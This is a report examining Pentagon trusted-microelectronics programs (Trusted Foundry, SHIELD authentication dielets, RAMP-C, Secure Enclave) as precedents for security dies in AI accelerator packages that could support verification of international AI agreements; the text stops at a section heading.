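# Defense trusted-microelectronics programs as precedents for security dies inside AI accelerator packages

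## Why put a separate security die inside another chip's package

A security die is a separate piece of silicon that authenticates, monitors or restricts the chip it is packaged with. The US Department of Defense came to the idea because its weapons depend on chips that others make. Since 2004 it has vetted factories, funded both a tiny authentication chip that fits inside other makers' packages and packages that combine parts from several companies, and begun to judge chips by evidence gathered during design, manufacture and test. People who design treaties on artificial intelligence now face a related problem, because some of them want security hardware beside the chips that train AI models. The department did not create its programs for that purpose, so any lessons for treaties are inferences.

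### From design to delivery

Engineers design a chip from a list of requirements, using software from specialist vendors and, for many standard functions, ready-made circuit blocks licensed from other companies. The finished layout goes to a mask shop, which makes patterned plates called photomasks. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses light and these plates to print the circuit, layer by layer, onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Each wafer holds many copies of the circuit. Technicians test the copies, saw the wafer apart, mount the good pieces in packages and test again. For Nvidia's AI chips, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that wafer testing and sawing take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and final test take about eight more. At some point, someone also loads the data the chip needs to work, including any secret keys, in a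 step called provisioning.

Many hands are involved, and each pair can do different damage. Areno (2020), in *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, an Intel white paper, divides a chip's life into seven stages and lists the known attacks at each. The trade association SEMI has a similar list of the companies that touch a single chip. Put together, and somewhat simplified, they give this picture:

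| Step | Who handles the chip | What a hostile insider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip company, software vendors, suppliers of ready-made blocks | Hide extra circuitry in a licensed block or corrupt the design software |
| Masks and fabrication | Mask shop, foundry | Alter the layout, copy it, or make more chips than the customer ordered |
| Packaging | Assembly house | Swap one component for another |
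| Testing | Foundry, assembly house or test house | Falsify results to cover an alteration |
| Provisioning | Chip company or its contractor | Load weak or duplicate keys, or leak the real ones |
| Distribution and use | Distributors, equipment makers, owner | Alter the part in transit or replace its built-in software |

Testing catches only some of this. Areno points out that nobody can try every possible input on a complex chip, so malicious circuitry that activates on one rare input can pass every test. Paperwork also has limits. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, a set of slides by Bernstein, Kane and Lantman for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, traces one Joint Strike Fighter component that changed hands 15 times before installation. It concludes that tracking custody is unworkable, but it also proposes an alternative, and the component it uses as an example was probably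 not typical.

Attackers at different stages of the supply chain may also cooperate. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) rates the danger of hidden malicious circuitry on a scale from 0 to 10. The rating is 10 when hostile people in design, in the integration of purchased blocks and in manufacturing all work together. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, who knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to hit. These scores are judgments and only rank the threats by severity. If the ranking is right, securing only the factory reduces the danger less than securing only the design would.

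### Inside the package

A die is a single piece cut from the wafer. The package is the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them to a circuit board. A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies in the same package. An interposer is a layer under the dies that carries the wiring between them. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a modern circuit board.

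A chip package can hold several dies, each made before assembly, perhaps by different manufacturers. The package encloses the dies and provides their external connections, and a shared interposer beneath them carries the wiring from one die to another. A security die in the same package can help protect the others, but its usefulness depends on where it is placed and who commissioned it.

AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models, already routinely combine dies from different companies in one package, though a die included to check on another would be new. The accelerators that Epoch AI tracks use an interposer to join logic dies from the most advanced production lines to stacks of memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, while TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all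 the advanced logic and dominates the packaging.

The last term, root of trust, comes from computer security. A computer can check its software against a cryptographic signature before running it, but the part that does the checking, the root of trust, has to be sound to begin with. The glossary entry *roots of trust* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." If the root is bad, every check that relies on it can pass without showing that the software is sound. The reason for trusting the root has to come from outside the system, for instance from knowing who made it or from taking samples apart.

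### Four things a buyer may want

A buyer who calls a chip "trustworthy" can mean at least four things. Authenticity means that the part is what its label says. Integrity means that nobody added anything malicious, such as a kill switch or a back door. Confidentiality means that the design did not leak, and for a military buyer it can also cover the chip's purpose. Access means that the buyer can get the part when needed and keep getting it. Glum's *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* counts the last three as dimensions of trust for the Pentagon. Authenticity is a separate property because it can fail when the other three hold.

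Someone who strips a used processor from scrap and sells it as new hasn't changed the circuit or stolen a design, but the buyer still gets a worn-out part. Bernstein and colleagues call that part a counterfeit and reserve the word "clone" for a copy made by a different manufacturer. The opposite case, in which a chip's own designer put in a back door, is worse for a defense ministry. That chip is authentic, so it will pass every authenticity check.

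The Pentagon's programs sought different mixes of these benefits. SHIELD, the tiny authentication chip, was for authenticity. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* page gives the goal as making counterfeiting too complex and slow to be profitable. SHIP, the program for packages with dies from several companies, was mainly for access. The US Department of Defense describes it as a way to get small, varied orders of custom parts through standard commercial packaging lines. Quantifiable assurance, the method that relies on evidence, concerns integrity and confidentiality. The US Air Force's *MQA Report* quotes a congressional committee's description of it as measuring and standardizing the protections that commercial chipmakers already apply to designs.

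The Trusted Foundry program, which began vetting factories in 2004, is harder to classify. Glum credits it with guaranteeing access, integrity and confidentiality from design to testing. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon's strategy covered integrity and confidentiality but left out the risk of relying on a single source. Both accounts can be true, because a contract with one advanced supplier guarantees access only as long as that supplier stays in the business.

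### The case for a separate die, and the catch

The factories that a government can vet most easily are rarely the ones that make the fastest chips. Nabeel and colleagues attribute this to cost, and Mak's figures support them. An advanced plant cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run. A buyer who insists on a trusted factory for everything will usually get an old and slow chip.

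With a separate security die, a buyer can have the large chip made at the best factory available and needs a trusted source only for the small die. Since the security die need not be fast, an older manufacturing process will often do. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a trusted interposer with built-in security circuits. It proposes having a domestic plant make the interposer on a 65- or 90-nanometer process, many generations older than the 3- to 5-nanometer processes used for the logic in today's accelerators. Another benefit of separate manufacture is that the foundry making the large chip never needs to see the security die's design.

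A security die can be far smaller than an AI accelerator. In 2015 DARPA planned for each SHIELD die to have up to 100,000 transistors and cost a fraction of a cent. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has 80 billion transistors, at least 800,000 times as many. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses the H100 figure to show how little room security circuits would take up. A simple die is also easier to inspect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests publishing a security processor's whole design, then comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen finished chips. Accelerator makers are unlikely to agree to this for their own chips because they guard their designs as trade secrets.

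This advantage shrinks as the die is given more to do. A die that only proves its identity can be tiny. Petrie and Aarne would like theirs to recompute the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which takes roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power. A 100,000-transistor die would be far too small for that, and the larger processor required would take much more work to audit.

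A genuine security die proves only that the die itself is genuine. It supports conclusions about the host chip, the chip it is attached to and is meant to authenticate, only if someone has tied the two together. For its SHIELD program, DARPA wanted a physical tie, with a die so fragile that nobody could remove it from a package intact. This would stop a counterfeiter from moving a good die to a bad chip, but it wouldn't help if the assembly house had put the good die next to a bad chip in the first place.

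Monitoring requires a closer connection to the host chip than identification does, because the security die must also track what the host is doing. Nabeel and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to stack a monitoring die on top of an ordinary processor. The monitor relied on connections inside the processor, so a manufacturer could defeat it by tampering with those connections, as its inventors acknowledged. Williams and colleagues raise a similar objection to security chiplets in general. Such a chiplet can monitor only the traffic that reaches it, and a malicious chiplet in the same package can try to avoid that monitoring. They add that the security chiplet's own manufacturer could compromise it. They propose putting the security circuits in the interposer, where all traffic between dies has to pass, but the assembler must still be trusted. In the 2020 design by Nabeel and colleagues,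 a trusted party has to make the interposer and assemble the system.

When the security processor is a separate part, an attacker could also divert some of the accelerators before the assembler adds it, as Petrie and Aarne point out. Building the processor into the accelerator's die makes this much harder, since the same mask prints both. But then the accelerator's designer and foundry also make the security circuits, and avoiding that is much of the reason for using a separate die.

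### Why treaty designers care

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that rival states will be reluctant to restrict their AI development without credible assurance about each other, and that there is no inspector whom all the major powers would allow to look closely enough. They propose sealing a processor in with the AI chip that could certify, for example, that a training run stayed under an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about it. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include on-chip verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates this approach highest for transparency but warns of severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers. Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. The Pentagon's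 experience is relevant to the supply chain problem, but a defense ministry can decide for itself which companies to trust, whereas Petrie and colleagues need a supply chain that every party to the treaty can monitor to its own satisfaction.

We should therefore ask three questions about each Pentagon program: how an outside die got into the package and who allowed it onto the production line, whom the buyer had to trust to rely on the result, and what anyone adopted after the development funding ended. Adoption is easy to overestimate, because a working prototype shows that engineers can fit the die and make it function, but does not show whether chipmakers would accept it in volume production.

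## The Trusted Foundry program: vetting the factory

The Pentagon's first method was to pick a factory, vet its workers and send sensitive orders there. It launched the Trusted Foundry program in 2004 with the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Mak, the two agencies worried about their growing reliance on foreign manufacturers and needed a manufacturer willing to take small orders. An NSA office signed a contract with IBM without competitive bidding, because no other US-based company could make advanced chips under the conditions the agencies wanted. In 2006 the Pentagon opened the program to firms with older technology and renamed it the "trusted supplier program", though most people still use the old name.

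### What accreditation checks

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon office in California with about 200 staff, decides which suppliers count as trusted. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* page defines trust as confidence gained by assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. A trusted source has to keep a chain of custody, guard against supply interruptions, prevent tampering, and protect the chips from reverse engineering.

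To vet a supplier, DMEA audits its procedures and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects its site, according to I-Connect007. Both the facility and its staff need security clearances, the government's permission to handle classified material. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023), a briefing on behalf of a group of accredited companies, describes the daily chain of custody as paperwork for every transfer, logs of materials and people, and keeping the parts in someone's line of sight.

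Suppliers advertise the Category 1A grade. DMEA's 2018 certificate for BAE Systems, *Microelectronics Trusted Source*, ran for two years and equated Category 1A with "Mission Assurance Category 1". According to Chesebrough, the Pentagon uses "mission assurance" mainly to set requirements for availability and integrity. In a statement that TechPowerUp reprinted, one chipmaker ranks Category 1A above both its own commercial protections and the handling that export-control law requires.

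Category 1A accreditation does not indicate how advanced a supplier's technology is, and a supplier can hold it without owning a factory. Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems Trusted Supplier accreditation* (2017) reports that Mercury Systems, a maker of military electronics, received it for chip design at a site in Massachusetts and for brokerage, packaging, assembly and test at a site in Phoenix. This is useful for a security die because a vetted supply chain can in principle include the step of putting the die into a package. But everyone in that chain works under the same government's supervision, so the program offers no example of a vetted die going into a package that an unvetted company controls.

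Pentagon policy requires an accredited supplier only for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. Chesebrough adds that the policy binds the Pentagon's own organizations but not its contractors, so each weapons program has to write the requirement into its contracts. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) cites an estimate that 2 percent of the Pentagon's chips come from the trusted supply chain. Much of that low share follows from the rule, because the great majority of chips in American weapons are off-the-shelf parts, which are exempt.

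A buyer who relies on accreditation has to trust DMEA, the investigators who grant clearances, and the supplier's employees. The certificate covers an organization for a period of time, not any particular chip, and a cleared employee could still sabotage one. Separate government laboratories examine some finished parts, but the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security* (2015), the record of an October 2015 hearing, shows how little they can cover. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer whose laboratory does this work, told the committee that the Pentagon uses hundreds of thousands of microelectronic parts and cannot solve the problem by testing. A member had suggested that 1,000 added transistors might be enough for a kill switch, and Hamilton pointed out that they could be hidden among the 20 billion on the largest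 commercial chip at the time.

### IBM sells its plants

By August 2014 the program had 64 accredited suppliers, of which IBM and 15 others could manufacture chips. Only IBM had leading-edge technology, and industry officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor for which Mak testified, that military contractors made little use of the others for that reason. Accrediting the other suppliers had therefore barely reduced the Pentagon's dependence on IBM.

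A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already warned of this in 2005 and urged action. It found that the department had no overall view of its future chip needs and dealt with supply problems as they came up. At the hearing, Mak attributed the delay to a lack of urgency. IBM kept renewing its contract, so officials treated IBM's presence as the solution to the risk.

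IBM announced in October 2014 that it planned to hand over its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, and the companies completed the deal in July 2015. GlobalFoundries is based in the United States but was foreign-owned. *GF Foundry 101* (Muldavin, 2022) recounts that Mubadala, an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government, founded the company with the American chipmaker AMD. The US committee that screens foreign takeovers approved the deal.

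The plants stayed in New York and Vermont, but the Pentagon now had to decide whether to trust their new owner. GAO found no near-term alternative to IBM's services. Andre Gudger, then the Pentagon official responsible for the defense industry, told the committee that losing access would cost his department more than $1 billion. Each foundry's process has its own rules, so moving a chip to another factory requires redesigning it, building prototypes and qualifying the new part for every weapon that uses it.

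Gudger's office therefore worked with DMEA and the security inspectors to make sure GlobalFoundries could get the accreditations it needed. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they lowered the standard. But the government that vetted the supplier also had a billion-dollar reason to want it to pass, and an outsider could not have checked whether security or that incentive weighed more.

The sale showed that the Pentagon's trust depended on plants IBM could sell, a weakness that better vetting could not have fixed. The Pentagon accounted for less than 1 percent of the chip market by Gudger's estimate, so it had little commercial influence over the decision. The government could have blocked the acquisition, but that would not have obliged IBM to keep making chips.

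### How old the accredited processes are

Engineers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. The National Academies conclude that the accredited plants are now far behind the leading edge. By their account, around 2018, when commercial companies were starting to spend billions of dollars on AI computing, the Pentagon's security rules would have forced it to make any AI chip of its own at 90 nm, the most advanced process the program then supported.

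That figure is hard to reconcile with reporting from the time. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, wrote in July 2017 that the government worked with a single plant, the former IBM operation, and that it could go down to 32 nm. An undated slide from GlobalFoundries helps to explain the difference, because it lists the processes at each of the company's American plants:

| Plant | Processes | Trusted status |
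|---|---|---|
| Burlington, Vermont | 350 to 90 nm | Held before Malta received it, and still held |
| East Fishkill, New York | 90 to 22 nm | Held before Malta received it |
| Malta, New York | 14 and 12 nm | Granted in May 2023 |

Merritt's figure of 32 nm fits East Fishkill, and the Academies' 90 nm is the limit of the Vermont plant. Futurum Group's *DoD Partners with GLOBALFOUNDRIES to Manufacture Secure Chips* confirms that both sites had trusted status while Malta was still negotiating for it. So 32 nm is the better figure for 2017 and probably for 2018. The Academies may have been considering only the Vermont plant. GAO's 2015 testimony may also have caused confusion by counting anything at 90 nm or below as leading-edge, a generous definition even then.

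The 90 nm figure may fit a later period better. In May 2022 the Pentagon agreed to pay $117 million for a supply of 45 nm chips, with production moving from East Fishkill to Malta (GlobalFoundries, 2022). Malta was not yet accredited. Muldavin's slides from June 2022 mark one American plant, apparently Burlington, as a Trusted Foundry and two others as in process. If that is right, GlobalFoundries' finest accredited process may have gone back to 90 nm for about a year.

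Before its Malta plant had trusted status, GlobalFoundries had already agreed to make 45 nm chips there for some of the Defense Department's most sensitive uses, relying on the plant's compliance with export-control rules, according to a company press release. Those rules limit which foreigners can see military technology, a narrower protection than accreditation. The department seems to have accepted this weaker protection when it needed a chip badly enough.

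DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' Malta plant in Category 1A in May 2023, and Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) reports that the accreditation covers the plant's 12 nm process. The National Academies describe this as the most advanced line in the program but say that military customers had very limited access to it for production. GlobalFoundries has stopped developing the most advanced processes, so it will probably fall further behind the lines that make AI accelerators.

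The Academies also doubt that the program pays for the companies in it. A supplier has to reorganize its business around the Pentagon's requirements and often gets too few orders in return to recover the expense. In September 2023 the program had 83 accredited suppliers by Chesebrough's count, of which 16 were foundries. GAO's figures for 2014 also come to 16 suppliers with factories, including IBM. In nine years the list had grown, but apparently not the number of places that could make a chip. (A Pentagon witness counted 22 suppliers with full foundry services in 2015, probably on a broader definition.)

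The program also causes delays. The Academies give the example of a chip for jam-resistant satellite navigation, part of a billion-dollar Air Force project. Engineers designed the chip quickly, but officials then spent years on the paperwork to justify using an American plant owned by GlobalFoundries or Intel, neither of which was making the world's most advanced chips at the time.

The Academies argue that as long as foreign companies lead in manufacturing, the Pentagon can have a trusted chip or the most advanced one, but it "cannot have both in the same chip." This is a serious problem for a buyer who wants an accelerator but a much smaller one for a buyer who wants a security die, since even a plant limited to 90 nm could make the trusted interposer that Williams and colleagues propose. The program leaves open how such a die would get into an accelerator's package, since the companies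 that do that work at scale are commercial and mostly Asian.

### Another decade with GlobalFoundries, and a second supplier

In May 2020 the Pentagon official in charge of modernizing its technology said that buying custom chips through trusted suppliers had failed, and wanted to replace that method with the evidence-based one, quantifiable assurance. But in September 2023 the department extended the old arrangement with a ten-year GlobalFoundries contract worth up to $3.1 billion, of which the company received $17.3 million at the start (Munoz, 2023). GlobalFoundries calls it the third consecutive ten-year contract for the Trusted Foundry business, counting from when IBM ran the business. According to DMEA, the contract is with a subsidiary, GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, whose facilities are in the United States.

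For more advanced chips, the Pentagon turned to Intel. In fall 2021 it gave the company a program called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial, or RAMP-C, to prepare Intel's newest process, 18A, for outside customers. These customers need a design kit, the rules and models that describe what a factory can make. In the early years Intel had not finished the kit for 18A, but the government paid companies to design test chips with it anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*, Stu Pann, who then ran Intel's foundry business, said the companies would not normally have done this. In return, Intel learned how the companies rated the process on power, performance, area and cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm took part, and the weapons makers Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in 2023.

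Intel (2026) announced on July 28 that it had completed RAMP-C. By its account, it developed the technology and design tools in the first phase, brought in early customers in the second, and supported military contractors in the third as they finished and tested prototypes of real products. Eric Makara, an official in the Pentagon's research office, said the result lets commercial and defense companies design and make trusted chips in the United States. Intel did not name any customer in the announcement that has ordered production chips because of RAMP-C. Tom's Hardware suggests that secrecy about military products may be why.

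Production falls under a second program, Secure Enclave, which is worth up to $3 billion. The government and Intel finalized it in November 2024, and Congress required the money to come from the subsidies it had set aside for American chip plants. Secure Enclave covers every stage from design through fabrication to advanced packaging, and Intel says the program also builds on its earlier packaging work for the Pentagon under SHIP. That makes it more relevant to security dies than the original program, which offers government customers only limited packaging services. Intel calls the new production trusted but does not mention DMEA accreditation in its announcement, so it is unclear how much of the vetting described above will apply.

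The arrangement also leaves the Pentagon relying again on a single American company at the leading edge, and that company's willingness to stay in the business depends mostly on commercial customers it has yet to win. Intel calls itself the only American company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge chips, which is nearly the position IBM held in 2004. In the second quarter of 2026, its foundry business lost $2.1 billion, and $293 million of that business's $5.8 billion in revenue came from outside customers. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung are building advanced plants in Arizona and Texas, but the National Academies expect both firms to keep most of their production at home and say that current policies prevent the Pentagon from using most of the advanced chips that foreign-owned companies make abroad.

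These arrangements have so far not covered AI accelerators. Nvidia ran test chips under RAMP-C and later bought $5 billion of Intel's stock, but the purchase does not commit it to making chips at Intel's plants.

### What the vetted factory does well

One benefit that defenders of the program cite is very long-term supply, which commercial foundries rarely offer. A weapon can stay in service for decades, while commercial firms drop a process once consumers have moved on. Chesebrough stresses that accredited suppliers take orders of any size and keep making parts after the commercial market for them has ended. The program's record gives this claim some support. The former IBM plants kept supplying the Pentagon after the sale, and when 45 nm production had to leave East Fishkill, it moved to Malta. But the government had to pay to keep the chips coming, through a new agreement that GlobalFoundries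 presented as a way to provide continuity of supply.

Keeping an old process alive for a few customers can be very expensive. DMEA runs a small foundry, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that it spent $32.4 million maintaining the plant between January 2014 and July 2019. The plant delivered five batches of wafers to five customers in that time, at a maintenance cost of about $6.5 million per batch. The National Academies acknowledge that this could still be a modest price if it keeps an important weapon working.

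The program's other strength is secrecy. A foundry has to receive the layout of every chip it makes, and a layout can reveal what a weapon does. Clearances and controlled handling guard against a leak, which tests on the finished chip come too late to prevent. A panel of 27 experts, which the Air Force convened in 2023 on orders from Congress, saw protecting secrets as the program's proper role. The panel described the Trusted Foundry as an overlay on GlobalFoundries' commercial production that protects classified information from disclosure, according to Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the panel wanted to keep the program and use quantifiable assurance alongside it. The department had told its inspector general that it could not plan a switch to quantifiable assurance until someone proved the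 newer method at least as protective, according to the US Air Force report on the review.

Chesebrough's briefing comes from companies with an interest in the program, but some firms seem to value accreditation. SkyWater, an American foundry, obtained Category 1A status for a site in Florida even though, according to Defense and Munitions, its Pentagon development contract did not require it. At the time, DMEA's director, Nicholas Martin, called accreditation a "cornerstone" of the department's approach.

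The program's critics and defenders mostly judge it by different goals. It has done poorly at giving the Pentagon the newest chips and seems to have done well at keeping designs secret, although undiscovered leaks would not appear in the public record. Its success at keeping out malicious circuitry is harder to judge. The Potomac Institute (2024), which is sympathetic to the program, warns that making a chip in America does not by itself ensure that it is free of defects or malicious additions. Accreditation also covers the people and the handling, but the evidence for a chip's integrity is still mostly evidence about its supplier. Only a buyer who accepts the American government's judgment of that supplier can be persuaded by it.

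## SHIELD: a one-cent authentication chip and how it was put into packages

In February 2014 DARPA proposed a program called Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) to check the off-the-shelf chips that accreditation does not cover, individually and regardless of who made them. Engineers would develop a security die 100 micrometers on a side, which DARPA called a dielet, to fit inside an ordinary chip's package. Anyone holding the chip could then hold a reader up to it to check whether it was genuine.

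### Six kinds of fraud

DARPA's 2014 program announcement, *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof*, linked more than a million suspect parts to known supply-chain breaches over the previous two years. It listed six frauds the dielet should defeat: selling recycled parts as new, making extra parts without a license, selling parts that had failed testing, marking parts with a false date or reliability grade, copying a part, and secretly repackaging one for an unauthorized use. Kerry Bernstein, who ran the program, later traced a fighter-jet component that had changed hands 15 times.

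A register of genuine parts would expose most of these frauds. A copied or overproduced part would have no dielet on the register. A false date or grade would not match the record for that dielet, and a part that failed its tests would either lack a dielet or have one that the manufacturer had recorded as a reject. A recycled part is harder to catch because its dielet is genuine and matches the record. Only some trace of earlier use would reveal the fraud, which helps explain why DARPA wanted sensors in the dielet despite its small size.

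DARPA promised "100 percent assurance" against all six. That could be true only if manufacturers fitted dielets to every genuine part of a given type. Until then, a part without a dielet might be an older genuine one.

Three organizations received the main awards. IndustryTap, a technology news site, reported awards of $12.3 million to the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to the research institute SRI International and $4.1 million to the engineering laboratory Draper. Northrop and SRI each built a complete dielet with its reader and software. Draper worked on sensors and on ways to make a die break when someone tries to remove it.

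### The one-cent target

Counterfeiters copy cheap parts as well as expensive ones. Bernstein and colleagues found that analog chips accounted for 25 percent of reported incidents, microprocessors for 13 percent, and transistors for 8 percent. Few manufacturers would add a security die that cost as much as the part it protected, so DARPA set a limit of one cent. AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, an interview with DARPA program manager Serge Leef, gives 25 cents as the starting price of existing security devices.

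The dielets had to be small to reach that price. Garrou (2017), in *IFTLE 363 IMAPS 2017 Part 4*, reports that one standard 300-millimeter wafer yielded about 4 million of Northrop's dielets. At a cent each, they would bring in $40,000 per wafer, which would have to cover fabrication, thinning, programming, testing and cutting. Testing the dielets one at a time, at one second each, would take 46 days per wafer.

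Leef told AFCEA that the dielet cost less than a penny, but this was probably a projection for mass production. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) reports that Northrop was to deliver 1,000 dielets in the second phase of its contract. That is a tiny fraction of what one wafer holds. The price also excluded the cost of placing the dielet in a package, buying readers and running a server.

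### Two designs

The two complete dielets had the same outline and function, but they came from different factories and got their keys in different ways.

| | SRI International | Northrop Grumman |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and process | TSMC, 28 nm | GlobalFoundries, 14 nm |
| Thickness | 30 micrometers | 20 micrometers |
| Secret key | 256 bits, loaded during testing on the wafer | Derived from manufacturing variation by some accounts, stored in memory by another |
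| Identity number | 64 bits | Stored with the key in 320 bits of memory |
| Package used or planned | Ceramic package with a well for the dielet | Dielet set on the package's metal frame before sealing |

Kane, Braun and colleagues describe SRI's method in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*. While the dielets are still on the wafer, a machine programs a unique key and identity number into each one's permanent memory and sends both to a server. Each dielet contains a full engine for AES, the standard American encryption method, and has two antennas made on the chip itself. Ordinary radio tags need a separate antenna, often much larger than the chip, and that would have been difficult to fit inside another company's package.

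The accounts of Northrop's key are harder to reconcile. Leef says that each dielet has a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns small random differences between chips into a unique signature. A manufacturer does not control these differences, so it can't easily copy the signature. But Kilopass (2017), the company that supplied the dielet's memory, says that the memory holds both the identification and the encryption key. The memory's 320 bits are exactly enough for a 64-bit identity and a 256-bit key, the lengths that SRI used. Perhaps the dielet used the signature to generate or protect a stored key. If so, Northrop's design was closer to SRI's than Leef's description suggests.

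The dielet had little area or power to spare for that memory. Kilopass had to fit it into less than a quarter of the dielet and read it using no more than 10 microwatts. DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) had set a limit of 50 microwatts for the whole device.

Neither dielet seems to have come from an accredited plant. TSMC was outside the Trusted Foundry program, and GlobalFoundries made its 14 nm chips at Malta, which gained trusted status only in 2023. The Pentagon was therefore willing to build prototypes of its authentication chip at plants it had not accredited, although it might have set stricter requirements for production.

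### How a check works

Nobody can check a dielet until it has been enrolled, meaning that its identity and key have been recorded in a database. SRI did this during wafer testing. According to Leef, a later database entry ties the dielet to a particular part. The dielet cannot confirm that entry, so it will still pass the check if someone records the wrong part.

DARPA's announcement and SRI's demonstration describe much the same check:

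1. The operator holds a probe over a marked spot on the package. The probe's radio field powers the dielet, which sends its identity number.
2. A phone or tablet connected to the probe passes the number to a server over the internet.
3. The server sends back a challenge, in effect a random number that it has not used before. The challenge is not encrypted.
4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key and returns the answer, along with its sensor readings.
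5. The server works out the correct answer from its own copy of the key. If the two answers match and the readings are normal, the operator sees a pass.

Engineers call this method challenge and response. An eavesdropper who records one exchange gains little, because the next challenge will be different and the dielet and server never send each other the key. The weak point is the server's database, which must hold a copy of every key. A thief who took it could imitate any dielet in it.

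SRI measured one to two seconds for the whole transaction, including internet delays. The radio link would account for little of that. An experimental radio about the size of a dielet sent 4,000 bits a second. At that rate, sending a 64-bit identity number, a challenge and an answer would take 80 milliseconds, excluding sensor data, if the challenge and answer were each one 128-bit AES block. An operator could comfortably check a tray of parts by hand, and DARPA expected automated probes to handle larger volumes.

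### Power from a millimeter away

A dielet has no room for a battery, so the reader powers it wirelessly. Current in the reader's coil creates a magnetic field that drives a current in a much smaller coil on the dielet. Arakawa (2017), in *Near-Field Wireless Power Transfer to and Communication with Chip-Scale Devices*, a thesis on supply-chain tags of this size, explains why this is difficult. The dielet's small coil limits how strongly the two coils can interact, yet a practical reader has to work from at least five coil widths away, or more than half a millimeter. Slight misalignment, which is likely with a handheld reader, weakens the link further. The smallest radio tag on sale at the time measured 0.4 millimeters on a side and had 16 times the area of a dielet.

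Zhao, Kuo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built the experimental radio mentioned above with SHIELD as one intended use, and described it in *A 5.8GHz power-harvesting 116μmx116μm "dielet" near-field radio* (2018). Their slides in ISSCC's *Wireless Connectivity* (2018), a set of presentations from a chip-design conference, give a range of about 1 millimeter, at which the radio captured 5.6 millionths of the reader's transmitted power. If a SHIELD dielet captured the same fraction and used its full 50 microwatts, its reader would have to transmit about 9 watts. The real dielets had different antennas and may have needed less power, but the estimate shows why they could not be read from across a room.

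The short range helps security somewhat, since an eavesdropper also has to get close. But it requires someone to handle every part, and the dielet has to sit near the surface of the package with no metal over it. Many powerful chips have a metal lid or a heat sink on top, and a reader's signal could not pass through either.

### Heat, X-rays and a die made to break

Recyclers usually have to melt solder to remove a chip from its old circuit board. Northrop's dielet therefore included a temperature sensor from Sandia, a US government laboratory. RFID Journal describes the sensor as a thin film whose electrical resistance changes at soldering temperatures. The change requires no power, and the next scan of the dielet detects it, possibly including how many times it has happened. The article gives the threshold as 220°C (392°F), but 392°F is 200°C.

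Freifeld and Chaparala, in *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, describe a different sensor, which Draper built. It stores electric charge on a part of the circuit surrounded by insulating material. Heat or radiation lets some of the charge escape, and the remaining voltage shows how much was lost. Each soldering cycle, about 90 seconds above 200 degrees Celsius, lowered the voltage by a recognizable amount, and an X-ray dose of 700 rads had a similar effect. Detailed X-ray imaging of a chip typically takes around 20,000 rads, nearly 30 times as much, so imaging a protected part would leave a clear trace.

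Legitimate use also affects the sensor. Factories solder every chip they mount on a board, so the sensor on a part in a finished radar should show at least one soldering cycle, while one on a part that a distributor sells as new should show none. The reading is therefore useful only alongside a record of what should have happened to the part. Heat and X-rays also lower the same voltage in Draper's sensor, so a small drop isn't enough to tell which of them caused it.

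To make the die as fragile as DARPA wanted, Draper etched a pattern into the back of the silicon. On a test wafer 10 micrometers thick, the grooves were 7 micrometers deep, which left 3 micrometers under parts of the working circuit. Anyone who pried the die loose would either crack it or change the stress in the silicon enough to disrupt the circuit. Getting the pattern right took many attempts, and some early patterns made the die stronger. The die also had to survive being placed in the package.

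### Cutting and handling

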